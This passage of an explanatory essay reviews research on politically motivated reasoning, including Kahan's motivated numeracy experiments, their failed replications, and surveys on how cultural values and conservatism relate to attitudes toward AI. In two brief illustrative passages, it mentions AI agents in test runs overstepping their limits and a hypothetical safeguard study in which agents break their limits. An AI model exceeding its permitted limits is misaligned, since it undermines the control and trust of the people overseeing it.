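In another experiment, published in 2013, Kahan gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test and told them it measured open-minded thinking. He then told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People on the left tended to rate the test as more valid when told that believers scored higher, and people on the right did the reverse.

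Experiments often find that people rate information more highly when it suits their politics. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined many of these experiments and found an average correlation of 0.245 between how well information suited people's politics and how highly they rated it, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) did not differ significantly.

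Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that such experiments often cannot show that motives caused the difference, because switching the result changes both whether people want to believe it and how well it fits what they already believe. A liberal who thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming would expect open-minded people to accept it, and so would doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics score higher, even with no loyalty to protect.

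Prior beliefs can strongly affect how people judge a source. Suppose Marta and Owen both think a laboratory is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right half the time. The laboratory then announces that AI is heading out of control. Owen, who thought this had a 50% chance of being true, has no reason to change his opinion of the laboratory. Marta, who thought it had a 10% chance, would expect a careful laboratory to announce it only 18% of the time and a careless one to do so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should now think there is about a 26% chance that the laboratory is careful. A survey would now find that they disagree about the laboratory's quality, even though they started with equal trust in it and judged it by the same rule.

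Tappin and his co-authors make the same objection to experiments that change the source instead of the result. A Democrat who likes a policy better after learning that Democratic leaders support it may be showing loyalty. But the endorsement is also information, because someone who has usually agreed with those leaders can expect to agree with them again.

Another problem with asking people to rate evidence is that their ratings may not match what they go on to believe. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking by women to a disease. They were more critical of it than men and women who drank little, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk of the disease. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand use this example in *Bayesian or biased?* to argue that researchers should measure the beliefs themselves.

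### Replies to the critique

*Of preferences and priors* addresses this problem in four studies with 4,010 participants in total. Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its result, and their ratings provided an impartial benchmark. Others rated it after learning the result. The researchers also recorded which result each person wanted and which they expected, and found that each independently shifted ratings away from the benchmark.

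The effect of expectations is open to dispute, because Marta's calculation shows that it can be reasonable to mark down a surprising study. The paper replies that critics have confused a description of how people judge with a rule for how they ought to. The effect of preferences is harder to excuse, but the finding depends on how well the researchers measured expectations. What people want and what they expect usually go together, so if the measure missed part of an expectation, the analysis could mistake that part for a preference. Even so, this effect is better evidence of motivated reasoning than a switched result alone.

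Kahan had already distinguished motivated reasoning from *confirmation bias*, in which people judge new evidence by whether it matches their existing beliefs. On his account, a person's political outlook shapes both their existing beliefs and the weight they give to new evidence, so the two can match without one causing the other. If he is right, researchers who adjust for prior beliefs may remove part of the bias they are trying to detect. He suggests studying new issues, on which people have no real prior beliefs, as the nanotechnology experiment did. By late 2026 it is probably too late to repeat that experiment for AI in general, but researchers could still use an obscure question about AI.

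### Evidence of known strength

Another solution is to give people evidence whose likelihood ratio the researcher controls. In the first study of *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues asked roughly 500 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. One statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After each answer, the screen showed the word TRUE or FALSE, which participants knew would be correct two times out of three. They later judged every statement again.

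The signal, TRUE or FALSE, has a likelihood ratio of two, so someone who gives a statement a 40% chance should go up to 57% after seeing TRUE and down to 25% after seeing FALSE. If people raise or lower their estimate too much when the news suits their party, or too little when it does not, the researchers can measure the bias exactly. They found little evidence that reflective people were more biased in this way. This precision makes the test less realistic, because political news does not arrive as a single word with a known error rate.

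In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler went further and gave people information that should not affect their judgement at all. He asked Americans questions with numerical answers. One question gave the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

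Suppose a participant answers 50, meaning they think the true answer is equally likely to be greater or less than 50. They then see a message that it is greater. The message comes either from "True News", which is always right, or from "Fake News", which is always wrong, and the participant has to say how likely it is to be from True News. Given their answer, both sources are equally likely to send this message, so the likelihood ratio is one. An unbiased person should therefore trust it exactly as much as a message that the true answer is less than 50.

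In Thaler's model, motivated reasoning multiplies the odds by an extra factor, which is greater than one for messages a person wants to be true. Because the likelihood ratio is one, any difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages should come from that factor.

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 and kept 987 participants who passed basic checks. On political topics, participants thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than one that did not. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and larger among strong partisans. Ratings of messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A second experiment a year later replicated the main results.

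Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. They tended to err towards what they wanted to believe, and Fake News always placed the truth further in the direction of their error.

This is good evidence that motives affect judgement, though the effect is moderate. The inference depends on people stating their median estimate honestly. If a Republican really expected a higher murder rate than they stated, they would have a fair reason to trust the message "greater". Thaler checked for such misreporting and concluded that it did not drive the results.

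The design could work for some questions about AI. A researcher could ask people to guess in how many of AISI's 122 test runs the agents overstepped their limits, and see whether AI enthusiasts put more trust in a message saying the true number was lower than their guess. The design would not work for the chance of human extinction, because nobody knows the correct answer.

### Changing the order

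Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political arguments. They used the principle that the order in which an unbiased person receives information should not affect their final beliefs. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, a party's endorsement should have more effect when people learn of it before reading the arguments than after.

In Little and Nunnari's first study, participants considered real US ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Some learned which party tended to support a proposal before seeing reasons for or against it, and others learned this afterwards. An endorsement had more than twice the influence of a reason in favour, and people found reasons more persuasive when they matched the endorsement. Many earlier researchers would have called this bias, but the endorsement did not matter more when it came first,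 so Little and Nunnari found no sign that it changed how people processed the reasons.

In their second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% among participants who knew their side before reading, so having a case to make seems to have changed how they read the information.

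These results do not necessarily contradict Thaler's. He asked about partisan disputes such as guns and climate change, while the ballot proposals had support in both parties, so participants may not have cared enough to distort the evidence. Both sets of results are hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans cannot judge evidence fairly. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) reviews earlier research and also concludes that it does not justify claims that partisan bias is pervasive or inevitable. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to this bias than ordinary voters because they spend more time arguing.

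### Cheering and paying for accuracy

A survey can also exaggerate disagreement because people do not always say what they believe. A Republican who privately thinks AI is dangerous might tell a pollster that it is safe to support a Republican president who promotes it. Researchers call this *expressive answering*. It differs from motivated reasoning because the person has not changed their mind about the facts.

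Expressive answering can exaggerate the gap between parties and create a false trend. If a president takes a side on AI, supporters may start repeating that position to pollsters, and the gap will seem to widen even though nobody's beliefs have changed. People who follow politics closely may be especially good at this because they know which answer helps their side.

Paying people for correct answers is one way to discourage cheering. Chung and colleagues cite two studies from 2015 in which payments or appeals for accuracy reduced partisan bias in the facts people reported. An offer of payment made after people have studied the evidence can change only what they report, but one made beforehand may also change how carefully they read.

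Chung and colleagues made this offer first, giving two-thirds of their participants the chance to earn $1 for the right answer. Participants saw a table of made-up figures and had to say whether cities that required masks were more likely to see COVID-19 cases rise or fall. The researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

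The money did not make people more accurate, since a dollar cannot help someone who does not know to compare ratios. Only about 41% of unpaid participants got the answer right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the table misled many of them. Payment may have reduced political bias slightly among the more numerate, from 15 points to 9, but the study could not confirm that the reduction was real. In an unplanned analysis, payment reduced bias among conservatives and increased it among highly numerate liberals. That odd result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

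Thaler's participants also had money at stake, because accurate answers improved their chance of winning $10. Cheering therefore lowered that chance, but only very slightly. Under his scoring rule, a person who overstated their trust in a message by 10 percentage points would lose, on average, one point out of 100 on that question, so some of the 9-point difference could still be cheering.

Paying people for correct answers about AI risk can work only when someone can check the answers soon enough. A researcher could pay people for correctly predicting how many AI incidents a government agency will report next year, but not for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payment.

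## Do better reasoners agree more or disagree more?

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. *Motivated System 2 reasoning* is the hypothesis that people use deliberate thought to defend what their group believes, which would make the best reasoners the most polarised. The best-known evidence for it comes from three studies by Dan Kahan and his co-authors, none of which concerned AI.

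### Science knowledge and climate change

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, surveyed 1,540 US adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and attempted 14 mathematical word problems.

People with higher scores were very slightly less concerned about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If people were unconcerned because they didn't understand the science, higher scorers should have been more concerned. Kahan calculated for a reporter that the less concerned people had answered 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, and the more concerned people 12.3. That small difference is no reason to think sceptics are cleverer.

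Worldview mattered far more, with egalitarian communitarians rating the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. Higher scores on the science and maths questions went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the two groups was widest among the highest scorers. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

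The correlations behind this famous finding are tiny. Even −0.12 corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists. Most of the gap of more than four points must also have existed among low scorers. A survey also can't show why skill and polarisation go together. Kahan and colleagues suggested that an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City risks losing friends by worrying aloud about the climate, and that a worker who knows more science is better at explaining the evidence away. They called this interpretation provisional and said it needed to be tested with experiments.

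Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff looked for the same pattern in a large US survey in 2017. Political or religious gaps were wider among people with more education and scientific knowledge on climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research. They found little sign of this on genetically modified food or nanotechnology. These results fit Kahan's view that people defend only the few beliefs that have become marks of group loyalty, but they also fit more ordinary explanations. For example, someone who has studied more biology is more likely to know which parts of it their church rejects.

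### Reflective people and an unwelcome test

In an experiment reported in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave 1,750 US adults the Cognitive Reflection Test. He told some that people who accept climate change do better on the test and others that sceptics do, and asked how well it measured open-mindedness.

In a control group that wasn't told whether believers or sceptics score higher, the left and the right both rated the test at about 3 on a six-point scale. Among those told that believers score higher, the left rated it 3.5 and the right 2.4. Among those told that sceptics score higher, the left rated it 2.6 and the right 3.1. The two sides were about equally biased, and conservatives did no worse than liberals on the test itself, so the results don't support blaming the bias on one side's poor reasoning.

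Motivated System 2 reasoning predicts that high scorers will show more of this bias. They did when Kahan told participants that sceptics had scored better, but when he told them that believers had, participants' own scores made no significant difference to how far left and right disagreed. His summary, that the most reflective people were the most likely to show the bias, is broader than this result. "Most reflective" is also a generous description of his top group, which included everyone who had solved at least two of the three problems; the average participant solved 0.65.

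### The skin cream and the gun ban

The strongest evidence came from a puzzle. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 US adults the results of an invented experiment. In one version, doctors had tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
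| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw only the four counts and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not. Answering correctly requires comparing the share who got better in each group. About 75% of the 298 people who used the cream improved, compared with about 84% of the 128 who did not, so if the experiment was fair, the cream made rashes worse. The raw counts can make the cream seem to work, because three times as many users got better as got worse, and more than twice as many people got better with the cream as without it. But the number of users who got better, 223, is the largest count partly because many more people used the cream.

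The researchers swapped the column headings for other participants, so the same numbers showed that the cream helped. They chose the numbers so that looking only along the top row or only down the first column would give the wrong answer.

Across the whole study, including the political versions, 59% of people answered wrongly, which is worse than random guessing. Numeracy helped a great deal on the skin cream version. Among people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% answered that version correctly, and political outlook made no meaningful difference.

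The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a story about guns. Some cities had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and others had not, and the columns counted the cities where crime fell and the cities where it rose. Only 57% of participants in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans who had solved seven of the nine numeracy problems with partisans who had solved three. The less numerate group was 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political side, and the more numerate group was 45 points more likely. Greater numeracy therefore seemed to increase the bias by 20 points, plus or minus 16 points.

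Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that numerate people work through the numbers when they dislike their first impression. A numerate Democrat might glance at the table, get the impression that gun bans cut crime, and stop there because she likes that answer. A numerate Republican who dislikes it would look again, work out the shares and find that the ban made crime worse. A Republican who is bad with numbers might dislike the answer just as much but be unable to find the error. In the model, numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points for Republicans and 32 for Democrats when the correct answer was welcome, but by only 3 and 11 points when it was unwelcome. The last two figures are uncertain by 16 and 20 points, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

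It is also unclear whether the numerate Republican is defending his group, a question raised in a later critique, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* People check surprising results more carefully than expected ones on all kinds of subjects. A shopkeeper who expected to take £400 and counts £4,000 will count again, even though he wants the higher figure to be right. If the Republican sincerely expected gun bans to fail, he had the same reason to check a result suggesting that they worked.

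Kahan and colleagues unexpectedly found that people in the political middle with average numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the gun ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. The researchers suggest that many people of all political outlooks already expected such a ban not to work. If so, prior beliefs strongly affected the answers. The analysis accounted for participants' politics but did not separately measure their prior beliefs about gun bans.

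### What happened when others tried it

Researchers disagree even about how many replications have succeeded. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, 2020) described four earlier successes, including Kahan and Peters' own replication with 1,596 people and an Australian study of 504 people that used climate change instead of guns. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, 2023) counted one independent success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results.

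Researchers disagree partly because they use "motivated numeracy" to mean two things. Some use it for the finding that people read a table better when it suits their politics. Others reserve it for the finding that numerate people are more biased in this way than less numerate people. Only the second finding supports motivated System 2 reasoning. For example, Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the effect, but Stagnaro and colleagues list the same study as a failure.

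Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people online, mostly British, and replaced the gun ban with a stricter entry policy for immigrants, asking whether it reduced radicalisation. They measured values on Kahan's worldview scales. Egalitarians and communitarians did worse when the correct answer was that the stricter policy worked, so values did affect how people read the table. But the more numerate participants were neither more nor less polarised than the rest, which counts against the hope that teaching mathematics will reduce polarisation.

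That study was too weak to settle the matter. Connor and colleagues ran out of money before they could recruit the 1,600 people they had planned. Participants also spent ten minutes researching medical treatments or immigration policy before seeing the table, which might have changed how they read it, but only 43% answered correctly, about the same as in Kahan's study.

*Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) used only 55 participants. In an email reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that it was misleading to call the study a failed replication, because its sample differed from his in size and in how widely people varied in numeracy and ideology. His objection has merit, since testing whether numerate partisans are more biased requires comparing several small subgroups, and 55 people are far too few for that.

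His objection does not work against the larger studies. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) had 3,000 participants, and its researchers published their analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose a convenient one afterwards. Yu and Opfer (2024) report in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* that the replication found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias. They call this a failure to replicate, while Stagnaro and colleagues put it among the mixed results.

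Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to answer Kahan's complaint. They used a *probability sample*, in which the polling organisation picks people at random from the population instead of relying on volunteers. One of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the sample would be representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants saw Kahan's numbers in a story about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

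People showed partisan bias: they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy also improved accuracy, by about as much when the answer was welcome as when it was unwelcome (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On guns, the subject of the original study, the pattern was if anything the reverse of Kahan's. Political bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only the story about taxes gave results resembling Kahan's, and those were not significant either.

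A defender of Kahan could point out that Stagnaro and colleagues gave participants the numeracy questions before the table. That order had removed political bias in the mask-mandate study by Chung and colleagues, but Stagnaro and colleagues still found bias. Yu and Opfer gave their 1,000 participants the table first, and they too found no significant sign that numeracy increased political bias. Their participants were paid online workers, the kind of sample Kahan distrusts. But the two studies have different weaknesses, so it would be surprising if both had missed a large effect.

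The evidence on other tasks is less consistent. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, participants judged two fictitious studies, and the more numerate were better at telling the results apart. It remained unclear whether numeracy also changed their tendency to favour the study they agreed with. By contrast, PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes how Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues surveyed 1,267 US residents five times between February and July 2020. Liberals and conservatives disagreed more about the coronavirus among those who had scored well on tests of numeracy and vocabulary.

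That result, like the one from 2012, comes from a survey, and surveys have supported the hypothesis better than experiments have. Skilled reasoners seem to disagree more than other people on a few heavily politicised subjects. But when researchers give everyone the same table of data, the best studies do not find that skilled reasoners interpret it with more bias.

### How skill could widen a gap without bias

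These two findings are compatible if skilled people differ more because of what they already believe or have read. Suppose Marta and Owen both start by thinking there is a 50% chance that people will lose control of AI this century. Marta's newspaper prints three reassuring reports and Owen's prints three alarming ones. A skilled reader understands each report fully and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2 in the direction it points, while an unskilled reader only partly understands it and uses a ratio of 1.2.

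If both are skilled, Owen's odds double three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, so he ends at 89% and Marta ends at 11%. If both are unskilled, Owen ends at about 63% and Marta at about 37%. The gap is 78 points between the skilled readers and 27 between the unskilled, though nobody has distorted the evidence to please a group. A perfect reasoner would discount the reports because newspapers choose what to print, but a numeracy test doesn't measure that skill.

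A survey taken at the end would look just like the one that made motivated System 2 reasoning famous. The coronavirus result also fits this explanation, because people with large vocabularies probably read more, and American news sources differed a good deal in what they reported in the spring of 2020.

Prior beliefs could also explain the results of the original gun experiment. Stagnaro and colleagues note that people who do well on reasoning tasks may rely more on what they already believe about a subject, without group loyalty playing any part. Yu and Opfer found some evidence for this. They asked participants beforehand what effect they expected gun control or the skin cream to have. On both topics, numeracy helped people more when the data confirmed their expectations. Group loyalty is unlikely to explain the skin-cream result, because skin cream is not a partisan issue. Political outlook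 was also only weakly correlated with what people expected of gun control (0.24), which may be why researchers who look only at politics get such inconsistent results.

Yu and Opfer did not originally plan that analysis, and some of its results are puzzling. With the skin cream, people were more accurate overall when the data contradicted their expectations (61%) than when the data confirmed them (37%). Stagnaro and colleagues tested the same idea in a better sample and found that numeracy did not make people rely more on their prior beliefs. It is too early to say that expectations explain the results that loyalty does not explain.

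Prior beliefs don't explain all of the partisan bias either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, people's readings of pandemic figures followed their prior beliefs rather than their party. But when Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Their measure may have been too crude to capture those beliefs fully. Taken at face value, though, the result means that politics moderately distorts how people read evidence, and does so about equally whether or not they are good with numbers.

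Much of the difficulty in these experiments may come from the arithmetic. Yu and Opfer showed half their participants the figures as shaded lines of equal length instead of a table, which let them compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped about as much with skin cream as with guns, so they seem to have made the problem easier for everyone without removing any political bias.

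### Curiosity and open-mindedness

In the 2017 paper, Kahan and colleagues allowed that some intellectual dispositions might reduce political bias, but they thought these were rare and distinct from numeracy, science literacy and cognitive reflection.

His best candidate is *science curiosity*, the tendency to seek scientific information for pleasure. In *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing*, also from 2017, Kahan and other co-authors reported that among both liberals and conservatives, more curious people were more worried about climate change. Curiosity did not push the two sides apart as science knowledge had. In an experiment, participants chose between two climate news stories. Curious people tended to pick the one with the surprising headline, even when it went against their politics, while less curious people preferred the story that suited their side.

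If people read different things because they like different things, as in the newspaper example, curiosity could narrow gaps by changing what they read. The evidence for this is limited. People can choose a story without believing it, and curious people may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. It is also unclear whether anyone can make an adult more curious.

The findings on *actively open-minded thinking* are more confusing. Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that liberals and conservatives who scored high on a scale of it were further apart on climate change than those who scored low. This is surprising because people who believe in considering contrary evidence should be less partisan almost by definition. One possible explanation is motivated reasoning by people who wrongly consider themselves open-minded. Another is that open-mindedness affects the two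 parties differently. Pennycook and colleagues found that it predicted the beliefs of Democrats better than those of Republicans. If open-minded Democrats move towards the scientists' view and open-minded Republicans stay where they are, the gap widens without anyone becoming more biased.

Some psychologists suspect that a different trait, the craving for a firm answer, promotes politically motivated reasoning, and they think this trait is more common among conservatives. Guay and Johnston tested this in 2022 and concluded that there was "no evidence that epistemic needs promote" such reasoning, as quoted by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the study.

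### What each account predicts about AI risk

The motivated System 2 reasoning hypothesis predicts that better reasoners will judge the evidence on AI more accurately, and agree more, as long as a person's view of AI doesn't indicate which side they are on. If the parties later adopt opposing positions, it predicts that better reasoners will disagree more. This could happen with one harm and not another. For example, better reasoners might divide over job losses but agree about cyberattacks, if views on cyberattacks weren't tied to anyone's identity.

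Suppose the skin-cream numbers came instead from tests of a new safeguard on AI agents, and that one party supports a law requiring the safeguard while the other opposes it. Agents with the safeguard stay within their limits in 223 runs and break them in 75. Agents without it stay within their limits in 107 runs and break them in 21. Agents with the safeguard therefore misbehave more often, in about 25% of runs compared with 16%, even though the safeguard appears to work at first glance.

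According to motivated System 2 reasoning, numerate opponents of the law will do the division while numerate supporters will accept their first impression, so they will disagree more than less numerate opponents and supporters do. If skill mainly improves accuracy, numerate people on both sides should be more likely to see that the safeguard failed. Supporters might still do somewhat worse, as people did in the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues when the answer was unwelcome, but numerate supporters should be no more biased than other supporters.

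If prior beliefs explain the mistakes, then each person's mistakes should depend on what they expected of the safeguard. An opponent of the law who thought the safeguard would work but objected to its cost should be as easily fooled as a supporter. Researchers could test this by asking people what they expected before showing them the figures.

An ordinary opinion poll would be much less useful. It might show that numerate members of opposing parties disagree more about the chance of human extinction than less numerate members do, but either motivated System 2 reasoning or years of reading different newspapers could explain that. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give skilled reasoners on both sides the same new evidence from a source that both sides trusted. If different newspapers had caused the gap, enough of this evidence should bring the two sides closer together, whereas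 people using their skill to defend their side would keep finding reasons to disagree.

The view that reasoning skill improves accuracy is least informative about extinction risk, because nobody can check whether people's answers are correct. It implies that numerate people will make fewer errors with the evidence, but not that they will be more or less worried than other people.

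## Do cultural values predict what people think of AI?

People can use their reasoning skill to defend their group's view of AI only if the group has one. Under Kahan's theory, hierarchical individualists, who admire industry and resent interference with it, should see little danger in AI, and egalitarian communitarians should see considerable danger. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly with surveys, which measure attitudes rather than how people weigh evidence.

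### A survey of four values

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults in May 2021, alongside a smaller group of experts. They measured four values. Individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's worldview scales. The other two were general risk aversion, which is the tendency to avoid small everyday risks even when taking them would bring larger benefits, and techno-scepticism, which is discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it. They asked about values before mentioning AI so that thinking about AI would not affect the answers.

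Participants then read a short definition of AI. They said whether they expected AI to benefit them and society, whether people should use it, whether it needed careful management, and whether the government should regulate it. They answered the same questions about three of six uses of AI: predicting crime, automating work, diagnosing disease, driving cars, personalising news and products, and controlling weapons. About 45% expected AI to benefit them, and about as many expected it to benefit society, but few had strong opinions.

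The researchers analysed the answers with a *structural equation model*, a set of linked equations in which one opinion can depend on another. In their model, a person's values and social background (such as age, sex, income and political orientation) influence how much benefit the person expects from AI, and all three influence whether the person supports using, managing or regulating it. To see what the values contributed, the researchers fitted the model once in full and once with every link from values to opinions about AI set to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in each opinion each version explained.

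| Opinion about AI | Without the four values | With them |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| It will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| People should use it | 46% | 47% |
| It needs careful management | 9% | 24% |
| The government should regulate it | 8% | 20% |

Adding the values more than doubled what the model explained in every row except the one about use. Use is probably an exception because people who expect AI to do good generally want it used, so expected benefit already predicts support for use well. Expected benefit also reflects part of the values' effect, since values influence what people expect. Knowing a person's values adds new information about their views on regulation, which expected benefit predicts much less well because someone who hopes for a lot from AI may or may not want the government to control it.

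The 47% is also uncertain. When the researchers instead removed the links from expected benefit to support, the share explained rose to 77%, although removing a predictor should normally lower it. They advise caution with this figure because one of the model's error terms for support for use was unusually large.

The other rows probably overstate how much cultural worldview matters. The researchers removed all four values at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much individualism and egalitarianism contributed. Techno-scepticism may account for much of the difference, and it is already close to an opinion about AI. One statement on that scale was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable".

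The model also assumes that values affect opinions about AI and not the reverse. This was reasonable in 2021, when AI was not prominent enough to change many people's general outlook. But the model's good fit does not confirm the assumption, because a model with some of the links reversed could fit the same data equally well.

### Why would egalitarians like AI?

Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as they are of most technologies. Surprisingly, egalitarians were too. As Kahan's theory predicts, egalitarians are the more worried group about many other technologies, such as nuclear power.

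The survey therefore fits only half of Kahan's usual pattern. If the effects of the two values add up, the people most in favour of AI were egalitarian individualists, a group the theory barely covers. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues could not check this because they analysed the two scales separately, not in the combinations that Kahan's hypothesis is about.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. For example, a black loan applicant might prefer a computer's decision to a prejudiced bank manager's. This is a plausible guess, but they made it after seeing the result, and the survey had no question about whether AI makes decisions fairer.

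Other results from the survey do not fit the guess very well. If egalitarians like AI because it takes power away from prejudiced people, they should like it less when it serves an army, but egalitarianism predicted more support for AI weapons too. The researchers suggest that this was instead because participants had just read that such weapons could put fewer soldiers in danger. Egalitarianism also predicted support for automating work, even though participants had read a warning about unemployment and inequality. The researchers also cite polls from 2017 and 2018 in which liberals, who tend to be more egalitarian, were more likely than others to expect AI to deepen inequality.

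The result could also come partly from how the researchers measured values. In small pilot surveys, Kahan's scales worked badly with reverse-worded statements, so the researchers kept only statements where agreeing raises a person's score. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. They would score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and might also say they favour AI. This could explain another odd result, that people who avoid risk in everyday life were more favourable to AI. The researchers found only minor differences when they repeated their analysis without the least attentive participants, but attentive people can also have a habit of agreeing.

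The comparison could also mislead because the model includes techno-scepticism, so it compares egalitarians with other people who are equally sceptical of technology. If egalitarians are more likely to think that technology companies care only about profit, and dislike AI as a result, the model would count that dislike under techno-scepticism. Egalitarians would then appear friendlier to AI than they are.

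The safest reading is that in 2021 egalitarians did not show the hostility to AI that the history of other technologies would suggest. The reason is unknown. The case also supports the earlier criticism that Kahan's theory cannot predict which side a group will take on a new technology.

### Conservatives and perceived risk

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI put conservatives off, as might be expected if it appealed to egalitarians. Some psychologists think that conservatives are more sensitive than liberals to threat and uncertainty, so Castelo and Ward expected them to see more risk in AI and therefore trust it less. Cultural cognition would more naturally predict the opposite, since American conservatives tend to be hierarchical and individualist.

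In the first of five studies, 400 people recruited online rated how risky it was to rely on AI for medical diagnosis, for driving cars and in general, and how comfortable they would be relying on it. More socially conservative people were less comfortable in all three cases, but only slightly. Conservatism by itself explained 1% of the differences in comfort with medical AI, 4% with driverless cars and 2% with AI in general. Women were about 10 points less comfortable than men on a 100-point scale. Conservatives also saw more risk in medical AI and driverless cars, but the link between conservatism and the perceived risk of AI in general was not statistically significant.

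Castelo and Ward thought the general question produced a weaker result because it brings to mind harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. They tested this by asking 417 people how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to diagnosing disease. A separate group had rated how much was at stake in each. Conservatives trusted AI less with the serious tasks but not with the trivial ones. The standardised effect for serious tasks was tiny, at −0.04. The analysis seems to treat each person's 27 answers as if they came from different people, which would make the effect look more certain than it is.

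The third study gave stronger support. Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to consider AI that recommends music or AI that drives a car. Conservatism predicted how risky the driving AI seemed (0.27) but not how risky the music AI seemed (0.04). People who saw more risk trusted the AI less.

Castelo and Ward acknowledge that their data are correlational and fit several explanations, so the data do not show that perceived risk causes the distrust. Participants also rated the risk of a driverless car and their trust in it within a few minutes of each other, and "it's risky" and "I don't trust it" are nearly the same answer.

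In the last two studies, Castelo and Ward tried to change conservatives' minds about AI in health care. In the first, some people read that AI would make access to care fairer, while others read that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity that should suit conservative morals. Conservatives and liberals disagreed less after the purity argument, but only because liberals liked AI less (their average support fell from 7.90 to 7.07), while conservatives' support barely changed. That study included only about 54 conservatives, so they recruited 200 for the second and added appeals to patriotism and tradition. Average support was 6.23 among those who read the conservative argument and 6.26 among those who read the liberal one.

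Castelo and Ward, like O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, found that conservatives were cooler towards AI. But O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found two exceptions that an explanation based on threat does not easily account for. Conservatives were more supportive than liberals of AI for predicting crime and for weapons. If conservatives disliked AI because its mistakes could be grave, they should have disliked weapons that select their own targets the most, since few uses seem to have more serious consequences. It seems more likely that they were responding to what the AI was for, and that they approve of strong police and a strong army. That is closer to Kahan's account, in which people judge a technology by the way of life it seems to support.

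### After ChatGPT

These results all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. O'Shaughnessy's participants read a definition of AI as something that blocks spam, identifies people in photos and diagnoses skin cancer. Someone answering today would probably think of chatbots, and has heard much more argument about them. Opinions may also have become firmer. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, 48.6% said that AI was very or extremely risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *AI Topline 1*, 2026).

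It is therefore unclear whether egalitarians still like AI. They might have changed their view of it without changing their values. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) point out in *Conditional Values* that egalitarians could welcome AI if they think it will widen access to things like expert advice, and oppose it if they think it will concentrate wealth and replace workers; both ideas are now familiar.

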